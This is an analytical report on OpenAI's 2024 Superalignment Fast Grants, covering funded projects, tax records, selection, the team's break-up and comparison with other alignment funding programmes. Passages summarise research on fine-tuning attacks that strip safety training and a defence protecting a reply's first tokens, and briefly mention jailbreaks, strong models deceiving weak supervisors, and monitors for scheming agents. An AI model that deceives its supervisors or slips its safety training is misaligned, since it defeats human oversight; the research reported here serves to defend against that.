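Before fine-tuning, both models had answered less than 2% of harmful requests. The last row is perhaps the most striking because nobody was attacking the model. After a customer trained Llama on summaries with no harmful intent, it became about fifteen times as likely to answer a harmful request. Protecting the opening of its answers prevented most of that increase.

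The protection made the models only slightly less useful. On most ordinary tasks, the protected models scored within two points of those fine-tuned in the usual way. The exception was Llama on school mathematics problems, where accuracy was 37.4% with the protection and 41.7% without it.

These large effects support the claim that the first few tokens matter, but the defence works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies the rule. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can apply it, but anyone who downloads a model can train it however they like. Qi and his colleagues also warned that attackers might adapt to their methods.

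The paper appeared in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), which cites it, aims to extend a model's safe behaviour to any point in a reply. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also cites it and studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The first five tokens of these models' output usually belong to the reasoning, so the defence would need at least some redesign. Citations show that other researchers are using the result, but they are not replications, and the exact figures, which come from two models of 2023 and 2024, may have little relevance to the systems of 2026.

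### The projects known mainly from their plans

The public announcements for the other four awards describe what the researchers planned to do. Oxford's project is the clearest example of interpretability research. Venhoff's research agenda formed the core of the proposal, which relies on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a model's internal activity produces its output. Torr leads the project and supervises Venhoff with Christian Schroeder de Witt.

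The UCLA experiments calculate overlap from the models' internal activity, which interpretability researchers also study. But the group compares two models' representations only as a whole, without trying to find out what any part of them means. To bring the two approaches closer, Xue and her colleagues have so far only proposed measuring the overlap along just those directions that other researchers have linked to particular concepts, such as honesty. This might let a laboratory predict how well a student would learn honesty from a weak teacher.

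Li and Arora planned to study the theory of weak-to-strong generalization and to design better training methods. The UCLA group did similar work, so OpenAI seems to have backed at least two teams on much the same question. That can be sensible, because theorists may find different explanations. The COVID-era programme also had two groups validate saliva tests, but in that case the answer was urgent.

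For his project at Virginia, Meng planned to test ways for models to learn from incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent labels, study how training should change as human knowledge grows, and compare human-made and AI-made training data. The comparison could matter well beyond alignment, because AI-made data is much cheaper.

### Did the grants bring in newcomers?

Among the identified winners, Li is the clearest example of the newcomers OpenAI hoped to attract. TTIC describes him as a specialist in deep learning theory, and its list of his current topics includes optimisation and how large models generalise, but not alignment.

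Others were already close to the field. Qi and Panda had worked together in 2023 on images that trick safety-trained models into answering harmful requests, and Pitis was writing his doctorate on how to design rewards, a central question in alignment. Torr is best known for computer vision, but his group was already doing AI safety work, according to Oxford's announcement. It is unclear from the records whether Meng and Mirzasoleiman had been involved in the field before. At least one of the six awards therefore went to newcomers, and at least two went to researchers already close to the field.

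It is hard to say who counts as a newcomer here. Machine learning researchers studied how to learn from faulty labels long before anyone spoke of superalignment. When a specialist in that subject applies the same methods to a weak teacher and a strong student, the grant may have changed the example more than the research. Burns, who wanted to recruit from ordinary machine learning, would probably not have minded, but a count of newcomers would tend to overstate how much the field had gained.

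It is even harder to say who stayed in the field. Panda later won another grant, at the University of Maryland, to make alignment more secure against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Venhoff's doctorate commits him to the subject for several years. Neither case shows that OpenAI kept anyone in the field who would otherwise have left, since Panda was already working on alignment before the grant and Venhoff proposed the research himself.

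### Would the research have happened anyway?

The founders of the COVID-era programme asked recipients what they would have done without the money. OpenAI does not appear to have published anything similar, so the evidence has to come from the timing of the research and from related work by other people.

The timing of the Princeton paper suggests that the grant made little difference to whether it appeared. Qi and his colleagues posted it in June 2024, about two months after the awards. They had developed its three attacks in an October 2023 paper, before OpenAI announced the call. A team can hardly plan, run and write up such a project in two months, so much of the work was probably under way when the grant arrived.

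The acknowledgements list six sources of support, including two computing clusters, a Princeton fellowship for Qi and grants held by the senior researchers. OpenAI's money supported Qi and Panda personally. It may have freed them from teaching or let them continue with the subject afterwards, but those benefits would not show up in this paper.

The UCLA paper is more likely to have resulted from the OpenAI grant. It came out in February 2025, ten months after the awards, so the grant could have paid for the research from the start. The group names only one other funder, the US National Science Foundation, which had given Mirzasoleiman a five-year award for early-career professors. That award might have covered the same work, but the OpenAI grant could still have influenced the choice of topic, which was one of the programme's aims.

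If the UCLA group had chosen another topic, somebody else might soon have found a similar result. Charikar and his colleagues had already produced a closely related theory with Simons money, and *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), a study of whether strong models may deceive the weak models that supervise them, had Chinese public funding. In such a fast-moving field, a grant for a popular question may only bring a result forward by a few months. That could be worth paying for if one expects AI systems that people cannot supervise to arrive soon.

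The grant probably made the most difference to Venhoff's doctorate. The proposal centred on his ideas and the money pays for him to pursue them, whereas an established professor can more easily move funds between projects. Torr's group might have found him another sponsor, but perhaps one with a different research agenda. If this is typical, the programme did more for students than for laboratories that already had money, and much of the benefit will come from work the students do after their grants run out.

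The unfunded papers on weak-to-strong generalization are also a poor guide to what would have happened without OpenAI. Nearly all of them build on the paper by Burns and his colleagues, which OpenAI published with its code in the same week it announced the grants. Some of their authors may have applied for grants and been rejected, then done the research anyway. In that case the call helped to produce papers that a count of acknowledgements misses. But the paper and the code were free to everyone, and might have attracted the same people without any grants.

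## What difference did it make that an AI company ran the programme?

OpenAI sells language models, so it had a commercial interest in the research it funded through the Superalignment Fast Grants. Methods for controlling more capable models would help it sell them, and evidence that nobody can control them would hurt it. It could also offer things that a foundation lacks, including colleagues who worked on the most capable models of the day. But it could change its priorities, and it broke up the team behind the programme weeks after the first awards.

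### Where the money came from

OpenAI announced the grants as a partnership with Eric Schmidt but did not say how much of the money was his. A commenter on Yadav's forum post about the call said, without giving a source, that the philanthropy Schmidt Futures provided half or more of it and that OpenAI publicised and administered the programme.

Tax records are firmer evidence. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI, then named OpenAI Inc and now the OpenAI Foundation, must publish an annual return. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 records $5,023,159 in donations received, up from $1,611 the year before. Its return for 2024 lists 14 payments labelled as Superalignment research grants, totalling $4,927,000. So the nonprofit received a gift of about half the programme's budget in the year OpenAI announced the programme, and paid out almost the same amount in grants the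 year after.

The public copy of the 2023 return omits the donor's name, so naming Schmidt is an inference, though the size and timing of the gift both fit. However, the nonprofit began 2024 with $20.7 million in cash and could have paid for the grants without a new gift. Schmidt still most likely gave about $5 million, which would make the commenter roughly right.

| Recipient | Paid in 2024 |
|---|---|
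| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 and $102,000 |
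| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |

University announcements and research papers had already identified awards at Princeton, Chicago and Virginia. The return lists ten more organisations, but not the researchers or their subjects. One of the ten, EleutherAI, is a nonprofit research group, but more than two-thirds of this money went to the first five universities in the table. The COVID-era programme also ended up giving much of its money to famous institutions.

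Nobody outside OpenAI can say where the other half went. The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or to foreign organisations in 2024, so in that year it did not pay for the Oxford award or send fellowship money directly to students. The award at UCLA is missing from the list too. OpenAI's commercial arm probably paid for these, or the nonprofit paid in another year. If each of the 14 payments was a single award and OpenAI spent the full $10 million, the other 36 awards averaged

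($10,000,000 − $4,927,000) ÷ 36 ≈ $141,000

which is close to the $150,000 that OpenAI offered graduate students. Much of the missing half may therefore have gone to fellowships. This is only a rough guide, since a single payment could cover several awards, as Princeton's may well do.

American charities have to disclose their larger grants to organisations, but companies don't. Whether the public could find out about an award therefore depended on which part of OpenAI paid for it. Even the half that was disclosed appeared in a tax return that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed only in November 2025, about 19 months after the awards.

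### Who chose the projects?

OpenAI has not said who chose the projects, and there is no public evidence that Schmidt had a part in it. OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024, so it can hardly have reviewed 2,700 applications by itself. The announcement credits 18 people, including the nonprofit's treasurer, Chris Clark, and the leaders of the superalignment team. Most likely the team chose the projects and the nonprofit paid for many of them.

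If so, employees of an AI company decided which outsiders would study the safety of AI. They could have favoured topics that were useful to their employer, or people they hoped to hire. Recipients who wanted another grant or a job at OpenAI also had a reason not to embarrass it. Paying through a nonprofit offers limited reassurance because Altman runs both organisations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other nonprofits worry about the foundation's independence, though it is not about these grants.

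There is also a good case for OpenAI running the programme. In early 2024 few people knew enough about superalignment to judge a proposal, and many of those who did worked at OpenAI. The nonprofit also had formal safeguards. It counted eight of nine directors as independent and had a written conflict-of-interest policy. It reported no grants in 2024 to its officers, founders, major donors, selection committee members or their families, whereas the COVID-era programme funded one of its founders.

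These safeguards cover only the half of the money that the nonprofit is known to have paid. The tax form also doesn't require disclosure of looser ties, such as those between a reviewer and a former supervisor or co-author, which are hard to avoid in a small field. But OpenAI did fund some research that could be uncomfortable for it. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda had already published attacks on safety-trained models when they won their grant, and their next paper exposed a weakness in the safety training that companies like OpenAI rely on.

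Schmidt has since shown that a donor can accept OpenAI's help without letting it run the programme. His foundation, Schmidt Sciences, started its own AI safety programme in 2025, with OpenAI providing its models and the Center for AI Safety providing computing power. Schmidt Sciences says the programme awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects that year. Researchers still depend on OpenAI for access to its models, but OpenAI does not hold the grant money.

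### What recipients owed OpenAI, and what they got

OpenAI told applicants it expected them to make their results public at the end of the grant. Its published terms did not mention who would own the results, or whether OpenAI could see a paper before publication or ask for changes. According to its tax return, OpenAI's nonprofit may require a written agreement and regular reports, depending on the grant. No such agreement for a Superalignment grant appears to be public, so outsiders cannot rule out further conditions.

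OpenAI probably did not claim ownership of the research it funded. Its nonprofit declared that its grants were exclusively for charitable purposes, and US tax law does not let a charity spend its money mainly for a private company's benefit. Universities also tend to resist giving a sponsor rights over a professor's work. Neither argument applies to awards that the company may have paid directly to individuals.

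The duty to publish is the best protection against a company that wants to bury bad news, because it applies to unwelcome results as well as useful ones. It also lets OpenAI's competitors use whatever the grants produce. OpenAI got a small advantage, since recipients had to email it every quarter but did not have to publish until the end. This probably mattered little, because machine learning researchers usually post their papers as soon as they finish them. Qi and his colleagues posted theirs about two months after the awards.

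Recipients could join a shared Slack workspace and, if OpenAI carried out its plans, attend office hours with its researchers. This could help a newcomer a lot, and a foundation cannot easily offer it. Suppose a student trains a large model on a small one's labels and finds no improvement. Someone who ran the original experiments might know at once that the training went on too long, which could save the student a month.

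The same contact can make researchers think alike. A student who takes every problem to the people who invented a method is more likely to try to fix the method than to abandon it. The Slack workspace was also meant to include alignment researchers from outside OpenAI, which would have reduced this risk if they took part. No recipient seems to have publicly described what the contact was like.

### Did OpenAI steer outside research towards its own approach?

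Weak-to-strong generalization came first in OpenAI's list of research directions, and the team that announced the grants published its own paper on the subject the same day. Few outsiders could have been working on the topic under that name before then. The team plainly wanted other people to take up its idea, since it had planned more than $2 million in prizes for work on this one paper before it moved the money into the grants.

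One worry is that if OpenAI's approach fails, a field that has copied it will have fewer alternatives. The sum was also large enough to matter, since it was about what Lightspeed gave to all its projects in 2023. Reviewers who have just published a method may also overrate proposals to extend it, even if they try to be fair.

The whole list reflected a broader assumption, set out in OpenAI's announcement, that superintelligence could arrive within ten years and that a concerted effort could solve the problem of controlling it. OpenAI invited technical research towards that end, so someone who thought that companies should not build such systems at all had little to apply for. Lightspeed, by contrast, had funded litigation and a movement to halt the development of advanced AI. A company was never likely to fund a campaign against its main product, so this is a weak criticism of the programme,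 but it is a reason for the field to have other funders.

In OpenAI's defence, applicants could propose topics that were not on its list, and publishing the list saved them from guessing what it wanted to fund. University laboratories could afford weak-to-strong experiments, which was a practical reason to recommend them to newcomers. Even the work at UCLA, one of the projects closest to OpenAI's own, supported a concern that Burns had raised about the method. OpenAI also required recipients to publish, which a company that only wanted flattering results would not have done.

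The known awards give little evidence of whether OpenAI favoured weak-to-strong generalization. Of the six whose subjects are known, three concern that topic or something close to it. If OpenAI had no preference, and gave a quarter of its awards to each of its three main directions and a quarter to everything else, a random six would still include three or more on weak-to-strong generalization about one time in six. The six are also not a random sample, because some are known only from papers on alignment.

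OpenAI could show whether its call for proposals or its reviewers steered the grants towards particular topics by publishing each research direction's share of applications and of awards. If weak-to-strong generalization made up half of both, the emphasis came from applicants responding to the call. If it made up a tenth of the applications but half of the awards, the reviewers favoured it. That would be more troubling, because it would mean that they had passed over many people with other ideas.

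The paper probably influenced outside research more than the grants did, because teams with other funding also built on it. It is hard to fault OpenAI for publishing its research.

### The team breaks up

The earliest award on record dates from April 2024, when the team was already losing people. Aschenbrenner, who had taken credit for the programme, was among the first to leave. Fortune (2024) reported in mid-May that OpenAI had fired him, reportedly for leaking information, but did not say when. William Saunders, another of the 18 people credited in the announcement, had also left earlier that year.

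Sutskever and Leike, the team's co-leads, announced their departures on Tuesday 14 May. Three days later, news broke that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into other research groups (Goldman 2024, citing Bloomberg). That was less than seven weeks after the first known award. By late August, Collin Burns had also left, according to Fortune, bringing the departures to at least five of the 18.

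Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, as the NE Herald reported.

When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI never kept this promise. They said that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that the team never received close to 20%.

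The meaning of OpenAI's promise is disputed. One person said the company never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, according to Quartz's account of the Fortune report. If the promise was 20% each year, a team that never came close to 20% did not get what it was promised. If it was 5% a year, the team might have received its full share for the first year and still been far below 20%. The repeated refusals suggest that OpenAI fell short even of 5%, but outsiders would need to know the team's actual share to be sure.

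The dispute was about computing power inside the company, and the $10 million for outsiders was a separate commitment. Critics could fairly say that the grants brought OpenAI good publicity while its own safety researchers were short of chips. But the grants may also have been the more dependable of the two commitments, because the nonprofit probably had about half of the money before anyone applied.

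### Did the grants survive?

The nonprofit's return shows that it paid the University of Virginia $200,000 in 2024, exactly the amount of Yu Meng's grant, so Meng's award arrived in full in the year that OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. The return does not give the month, so some of the 14 payments may have gone out before 17 May. It also does not show whether OpenAI paid any instalments due in 2025 for two-year projects. But when Virginia and Oxford announced their grants that autumn, both treated the research as going ahead.

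There is much less evidence about mentoring. Neither OpenAI nor any recipient seems to have said publicly whether the office hours took place or how long the Slack workspace stayed active. Some of the team's members moved to other groups at OpenAI and could have kept answering questions, and recipients could still talk to each other. But the two people who led the research had left, and Burns, who had presented the weak-to-strong work, had also left by August. These departures suggest that recipients got less help than OpenAI had planned, though nobody has documented it.

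OpenAI does not appear to have announced a second round of grants or the hoped-for renewal of the student fellowship, or to have explained why not. The end of the team is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI may also have been disappointed with the results or decided to spend the money elsewhere. Its 2026 Safety Fellowship is a new programme, not a continuation.

By then OpenAI had also closed two later teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to The Next Web. A two-year project that began in April 2024 would have outlasted all three teams. An established professor could finish such a project without a contact at OpenAI. A doctoral student on a one-year fellowship was more vulnerable, because a doctorate takes several years and the student would have needed other funding by the summer of 2025.

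## How do slower alignment programmes compare?

Several funders have reviewed alignment proposals more slowly and in more than one round. The best documented example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched on 30 July 2025. Like OpenAI's programme, it took applications worldwide, welcomed people new to alignment and offered large grants. It offered £50,000 to £1 million, and computing time was also available. AISI announced its 60 winners on 20 February 2026, almost seven months after the launch.

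### A short form, then a long one

Applicants began with an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. They also listed five relevant pieces of earlier work. The deadline was 10 September, and the institute planned to announce the shortlist a week later.

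Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal and a detailed budget. Each worked with a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who advised on methods, risks and costs. A separate panel assessed the proposals, and the institute planned to give final decisions between 5 and 19 November.

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 of them:

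shortlisted = 101 ÷ 800 ≈ 13%

funded, out of those shortlisted = 60 ÷ 101 ≈ 59%

funded, out of all applicants = 60 ÷ 800 = 7.5%

The overall acceptance rate is about four times OpenAI's 1.9%. Most of the selection happened at the first stage, which was meant to be as quick as a fast grant. About 700 people wrote no more than a few pages and should have heard they were rejected within a week of the deadline, whereas OpenAI promised an answer in four weeks. If each form took 15 minutes to read and mark, 800 forms would take 200 hours, or a week's work for six people. The institute has not said when it sent out the shortlist, so this stage may have taken longer.

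The two stages also saved applicants a lot of writing. Suppose the short form took 10 hours and the full application another 60. These figures are guesses, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them:

two stages = (800 × 10 + 101 × 60) ÷ 60 ≈ 234 hours per award

everyone writes the full application = (800 × 70) ÷ 60 ≈ 933 hours per award

That is still about twice the 108 hours per award in OpenAI's call, assuming each OpenAI application took two hours. The 41 teams rejected at the second stage fared worst, though they did get a month of expert advice. Applicants who missed the shortlist got no individual feedback.

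### Little room for a champion

The institute judged proposals on five criteria: relevance to its aims, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and whether the team and budget were likely to deliver. A proposal had to pass all five, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). This rule is demanding because even a proposal with an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

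This is the opposite of the COVID-era programme's champion rule, because one weakness could rule out a proposal that everybody otherwise admired. The institute also kept research sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", so the person who knew a proposal best could not argue for it. That was reasonable, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal would struggle to judge it impartially. But the same sponsors had reviewed the short forms, so an enthusiastic sponsor could still have helped a proposal at that stage, when seven in eight applicants dropped out.

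The rules still led to a varied set of projects. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how incentives, and limits on what an AI system remembers, could help control it. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. Neither project would have fitted easily into OpenAI's 2023 list. A month with an alignment researcher is probably most useful to people like these, who are experts in their own subjects but may not know what alignment research needs.

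The institute was less open to beginners. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the money, which ruled out most doctoral students, and the institute told career changers without a research record that approval was "less likely". Independent researchers could apply, but usually only through a host organisation. The winners came from only 8 countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a press release from the British technology ministry (DSIT).

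### Where the time went

The first round lasted 205 days, of which applicants had 42 to send in the short form. The other 163 were far more than the institute had planned:

planned wait = 10 September to 5–19 November = 56 to 70 days

wait until the public announcement = 10 September to 20 February = 163 days

The public announcement came three months after the last planned decision date, but the review may not have run that late. Winners may have heard privately in November. Ministers announced the grants at the end of an international AI summit in India, and governments often save good news for such occasions.

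A shortage of money may also have caused some of the delay. The fund had just over £15 million at its launch and £27 million by February. OpenAI announced its contribution on 19 February, the day before the awards, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI said the money would fund more of the projects that had already passed review in the current round. Some winners were therefore probably waiting for donors rather than reviewers, as some of the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants had in 2023.

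Even the planned wait was long compared with some of the research. The institute recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funded directly and 6 to 24 months for others, so a team with a four-month project could have spent longer waiting for the announcement than doing the work.

Winners also had to wait for payment. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases (UK AI Security Institute, *How to apply*). Small teams will find this hardest. Recipients also typically have a monthly call with their sponsor, whereas OpenAI asked only for a short email every quarter. These checks make it easier for the institute to stop a failing project than for a funder that has sent all the money at the start.

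### What the £27 million covers

The £27 million is the total that the coalition of governments, companies and foundations behind the project had made available by February 2026. It is not a record of what the winners had received. A later page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, gives "over £27 million" as the sum awarded in the first round. If so, the average award was

£27 million ÷ 60 = £450,000

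or about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. This is best treated as a ceiling, because the February announcements describe the money as available, not awarded, and the institute was then still planning a second round. Actual payments must have been lower at first in any case, since the institute pays in arrears.

At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects, a third of the shortlist. So much of the high success rate at the second stage may be due to the extra donors.

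OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) made up roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI said the money did not influence the choice of projects, though the institute's rules would have allowed it to, since each funder could score applications by its own criteria. The statement is believable because the proposals had been through expert review before OpenAI announced the grant. OpenAI was much less involved in choosing projects than it was in 2024, when its own staff most likely picked the winners.

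In February the institute promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026. It has since closed applications and now says it is "unlikely" to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It has not explained the change. If the first round used all £27 million, a second would have needed new donations. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but the article does not mention a share for outside researchers.

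The cancellation matters to the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants because the institute had told them they could revise their proposals and reapply. This programme reviewed proposals carefully but, like OpenAI's, held only one round.

### The institute's earlier attempts at speed

AISI had once used the name "fast grants" itself, for a scheme it announced in May 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The scheme funded research on the risks AI poses to the systems around it, such as hospitals and power grids (UK AI Safety Institute, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024)). It made about 20 awards, as expected, but used far more reviewers per application than the COVID-era programme, which had 20 reviewers for 6,000 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice (UK AI Security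 Institute, *Strengthening AI resilience*).

The institute funded under 7% of applicants, giving each up to £200,000. Its announcement of the winners is undated but uses the name the institute adopted in February 2025, so the process probably took at least nine months from the first notice. By then the institute had dropped "fast" from the programme's title. The winners included Philip Torr of Oxford, whose group also had a Superalignment grant.

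The institute tried again in March 2025 with the Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. It allowed two to four weeks for a first answer, about two for improving the proposal and four for the final decision, or 8 to 10 weeks in total (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*). The ministry promised to announce winners within 12 weeks of the opening, by 28 May (DSIT (2025)). But the institute scheduled a webinar for 12 June to tell prospective applicants what it wanted to fund, so it was evidently still taking proposals after 28 May. It may have answered individual applicants on time.

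### Foundations and companies

Schmidt Sciences' $10 million AI Safety Science programme gave its 27 projects an average of about $370,000 each. That is almost twice the average Superalignment award, which came from a budget of the same size. The foundation looked for early-stage, high-risk ideas in basic research (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Kang's project tests whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks, and Li's builds a virtual environment for testing models and agents automatically. The number of applicants and the length of the review are unknown, so the programme can't be ranked on speed or selectivity.

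Leading AI developers and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The 11 recipients in its second group shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals, an acceptance rate of at most 11%, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund issued its calls for proposals in late 2024 and announced the awards after June 2025, at least five months later.

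The Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over management. Only some of the fund's grants support alignment research. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, but several other recipients work on biological threats or cybersecurity.

These programmes depend on many of the same donors. OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences both supported the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and Jaan Tallinn, the main funder of Lightspeed, also gave to the AI Safety Fund. An applicant can approach several programmes, but several may shrink together if one of these donors loses interest in alignment.

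OpenAI's new programme, the Safety Fellowship, funds people rather than projects. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor. They can work in Berkeley or remotely, and must produce substantial work such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI asked applicants for references and valued research ability over formal credentials. Fellows get credits to use OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they cannot study the internals of unreleased models.

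OpenAI's announcement does not give the budget, the stipend or the number of places, and the number of applicants is unknown. The timetable is slow for such a short programme. Applications opened on 6 April, 161 days before the start, and the fellowship lasts 144 days. OpenAI said it would notify only successful applicants.

FAR.AI, a research organisation that Lightspeed funded, restricted who could apply for its grants. It had $12 million from Open Philanthropy but too few people to evaluate an open call, so it considered only researchers whom established experts had nominated (FAR.AI, *Grantmaking*). One of these grants went to Ashwinee Panda at Maryland. Requiring nominations saves reading time but excludes newcomers without the right contacts.

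### Who still answers within weeks?

The quickest open programme in 2026 makes very small grants. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, offers up to $20,000 for projects, computing, travel and events in AI safety or biosecurity. According to BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, the form takes about 15 minutes and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot's early target was around five working days (*We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*), and by its own figures it has met that target while growing from 77 grants to 1,362. BlueDot pays the grant as a lump sum after the recipient submits a claim and BlueDot completes its checks.

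Those 1,362 grants total $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. That can pay for a few weeks of experiments, but not for the year of research that OpenAI's 2024 fellowship supported. BlueDot can decide quickly partly because a mistake loses little money. It also already knows many applicants, since its course participants, alumni and facilitators are more likely to get a grant. Others may apply, but sanctions and other restrictions prevent BlueDot from sending money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India.

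For larger sums, BlueDot offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to start a project or organisation, and promises a decision in about four weeks. It has made 19, averaging $79,000, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. Its 84 career transition grants, for people moving into the field full-time, average $63,000, and the application form takes 45 minutes. It is unknown how long decisions on these larger grants actually take.

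The closest match to OpenAI's call in size and pace is for policy research. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could help make AI safe. Most grants were to be between $100,000 and $2 million, the same range as OpenAI's. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the foundation promised an initial form that takes under an hour, a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight. Applications closed on 23 October, so the last applicants should hear by 18 December. The two-step process lets the foundation reply to everyone early and spend more time on promising proposals.

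Lightcone Commons takes about two months except in urgent cases. AI companies have also begun to offer help in kind. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company's research interests include safety training that survives later fine-tuning, a problem Xiangyu Qi and his colleagues studied with OpenAI's money. Credits can't cover living expenses, so they suit researchers who have a secure salary and whose main expense is computing.

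An alignment researcher who needs a few thousand dollars can therefore get an answer within a week, while one who needs several hundred thousand usually waits months. Ordinary public funders may eventually narrow that gap. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, aims to at least halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031. From October 2026 it is introducing measures that include testing whether its own staff can reject some applications early, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*.

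### The programmes side by side

The table counts days from the deadline, or from the application if there was no deadline. It separates promises from results because funders have published far more promises than results. The averages use the total awarded, which may differ from the amount paid.

| Programme | Hours to apply | Days to a decision | Acceptance rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
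| COVID-era Fast Grants, 2020 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 promised; 5 for the first grants | 4% | $190,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Unknown | 29 (median, 2022 to April 2023) | 19% (May 2023 to March 2024) | $40,000 (same period) |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | 1 to 2 | About 30 promised; 33 for at least some | 16% | $101,000 |
| Superalignment Fast Grants, 2024 | Unknown | 28 promised; actual unknown | 1.9% | $200,000, if OpenAI spent the full budget |
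| AISI systemic safety grants, announced 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Under 7% | Unknown; maximum £200,000 |
| AISI Challenge Fund, 2025 | Unknown | 56 to 70 promised; actual unknown | Unknown | Unknown; range £50,000 to £200,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences AI Safety Science, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | $370,000 |
| AI Safety Fund, second group, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | At most 11% | At least $450,000 |
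| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | Unknown | 56 to 70 promised; 163 to the public announcement | 7.5% | At most about £450,000 ($600,000) |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship, 2026 | Unknown | 83 promised; actual unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lightcone Commons, first round, 2026 | "A few minutes" advertised | 61 promised; actual unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 0.25 | 5 on average | Unknown | $3,200 |
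| BlueDot career transition grants | 0.75 | Unknown | Unknown | $63,000 |
| BlueDot seed grants | Unknown | About 28 promised; actual unknown | Unknown | $79,000 |
| Astralis Foundation policy call, 2026 | Under 1 | 56 promised; still open on 5 December | Unknown | Unknown; most $100,000 to $2 million |

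## What does deciding quickly gain, and what does it cost?

The COVID-era Fast Grants made their first awards within days, while the Alignment Project took more than five months to announce its winners. Deciding quickly lets research start sooner, but the funder may choose worse projects. How much worse depends on how a slower funder uses the extra time, much of which passes without anyone reading applications.

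### Waiting and reviewing

An NIH application probably gets about fifteen hours of individual reading over 8 to 20 months, and spends most of those months in queues. A funder could remove the queues without cutting any reading time, so a quick decision doesn't have to be careless. Using more reviewers doesn't have to slow the decision either, because ten people can read an application in the same week as three, if the funder can find that many.

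Finding enough reviewers is the difficulty in a large open call. If each reading takes an hour, three readings of each of the 2,700 applications OpenAI received would take 8,100 hours, or four weeks' work for about 50 people. Ten readings of each would take 27,000 hours, or 13 to 14 weeks for the same 50 people. Deciding in four weeks would then require about 170 people.

Asking each reviewer to work harder seems to reduce disagreement only a little. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reviewers whose role required an in-depth assessment disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. Outside experts in the subject disagreed about 15% more, perhaps because they noticed more debatable points or received the hardest applications.

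### How far reviewers agree

Reviewer reliability measures how much two reviewers of the same application agree, from 0 (no more than by chance) to 1 (completely). At the Norwegian funders, a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would have to average 8 to 14 reviews per application, roughly two to three times as many as they collected. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.2 to 0.4 for funders in the US and Europe.

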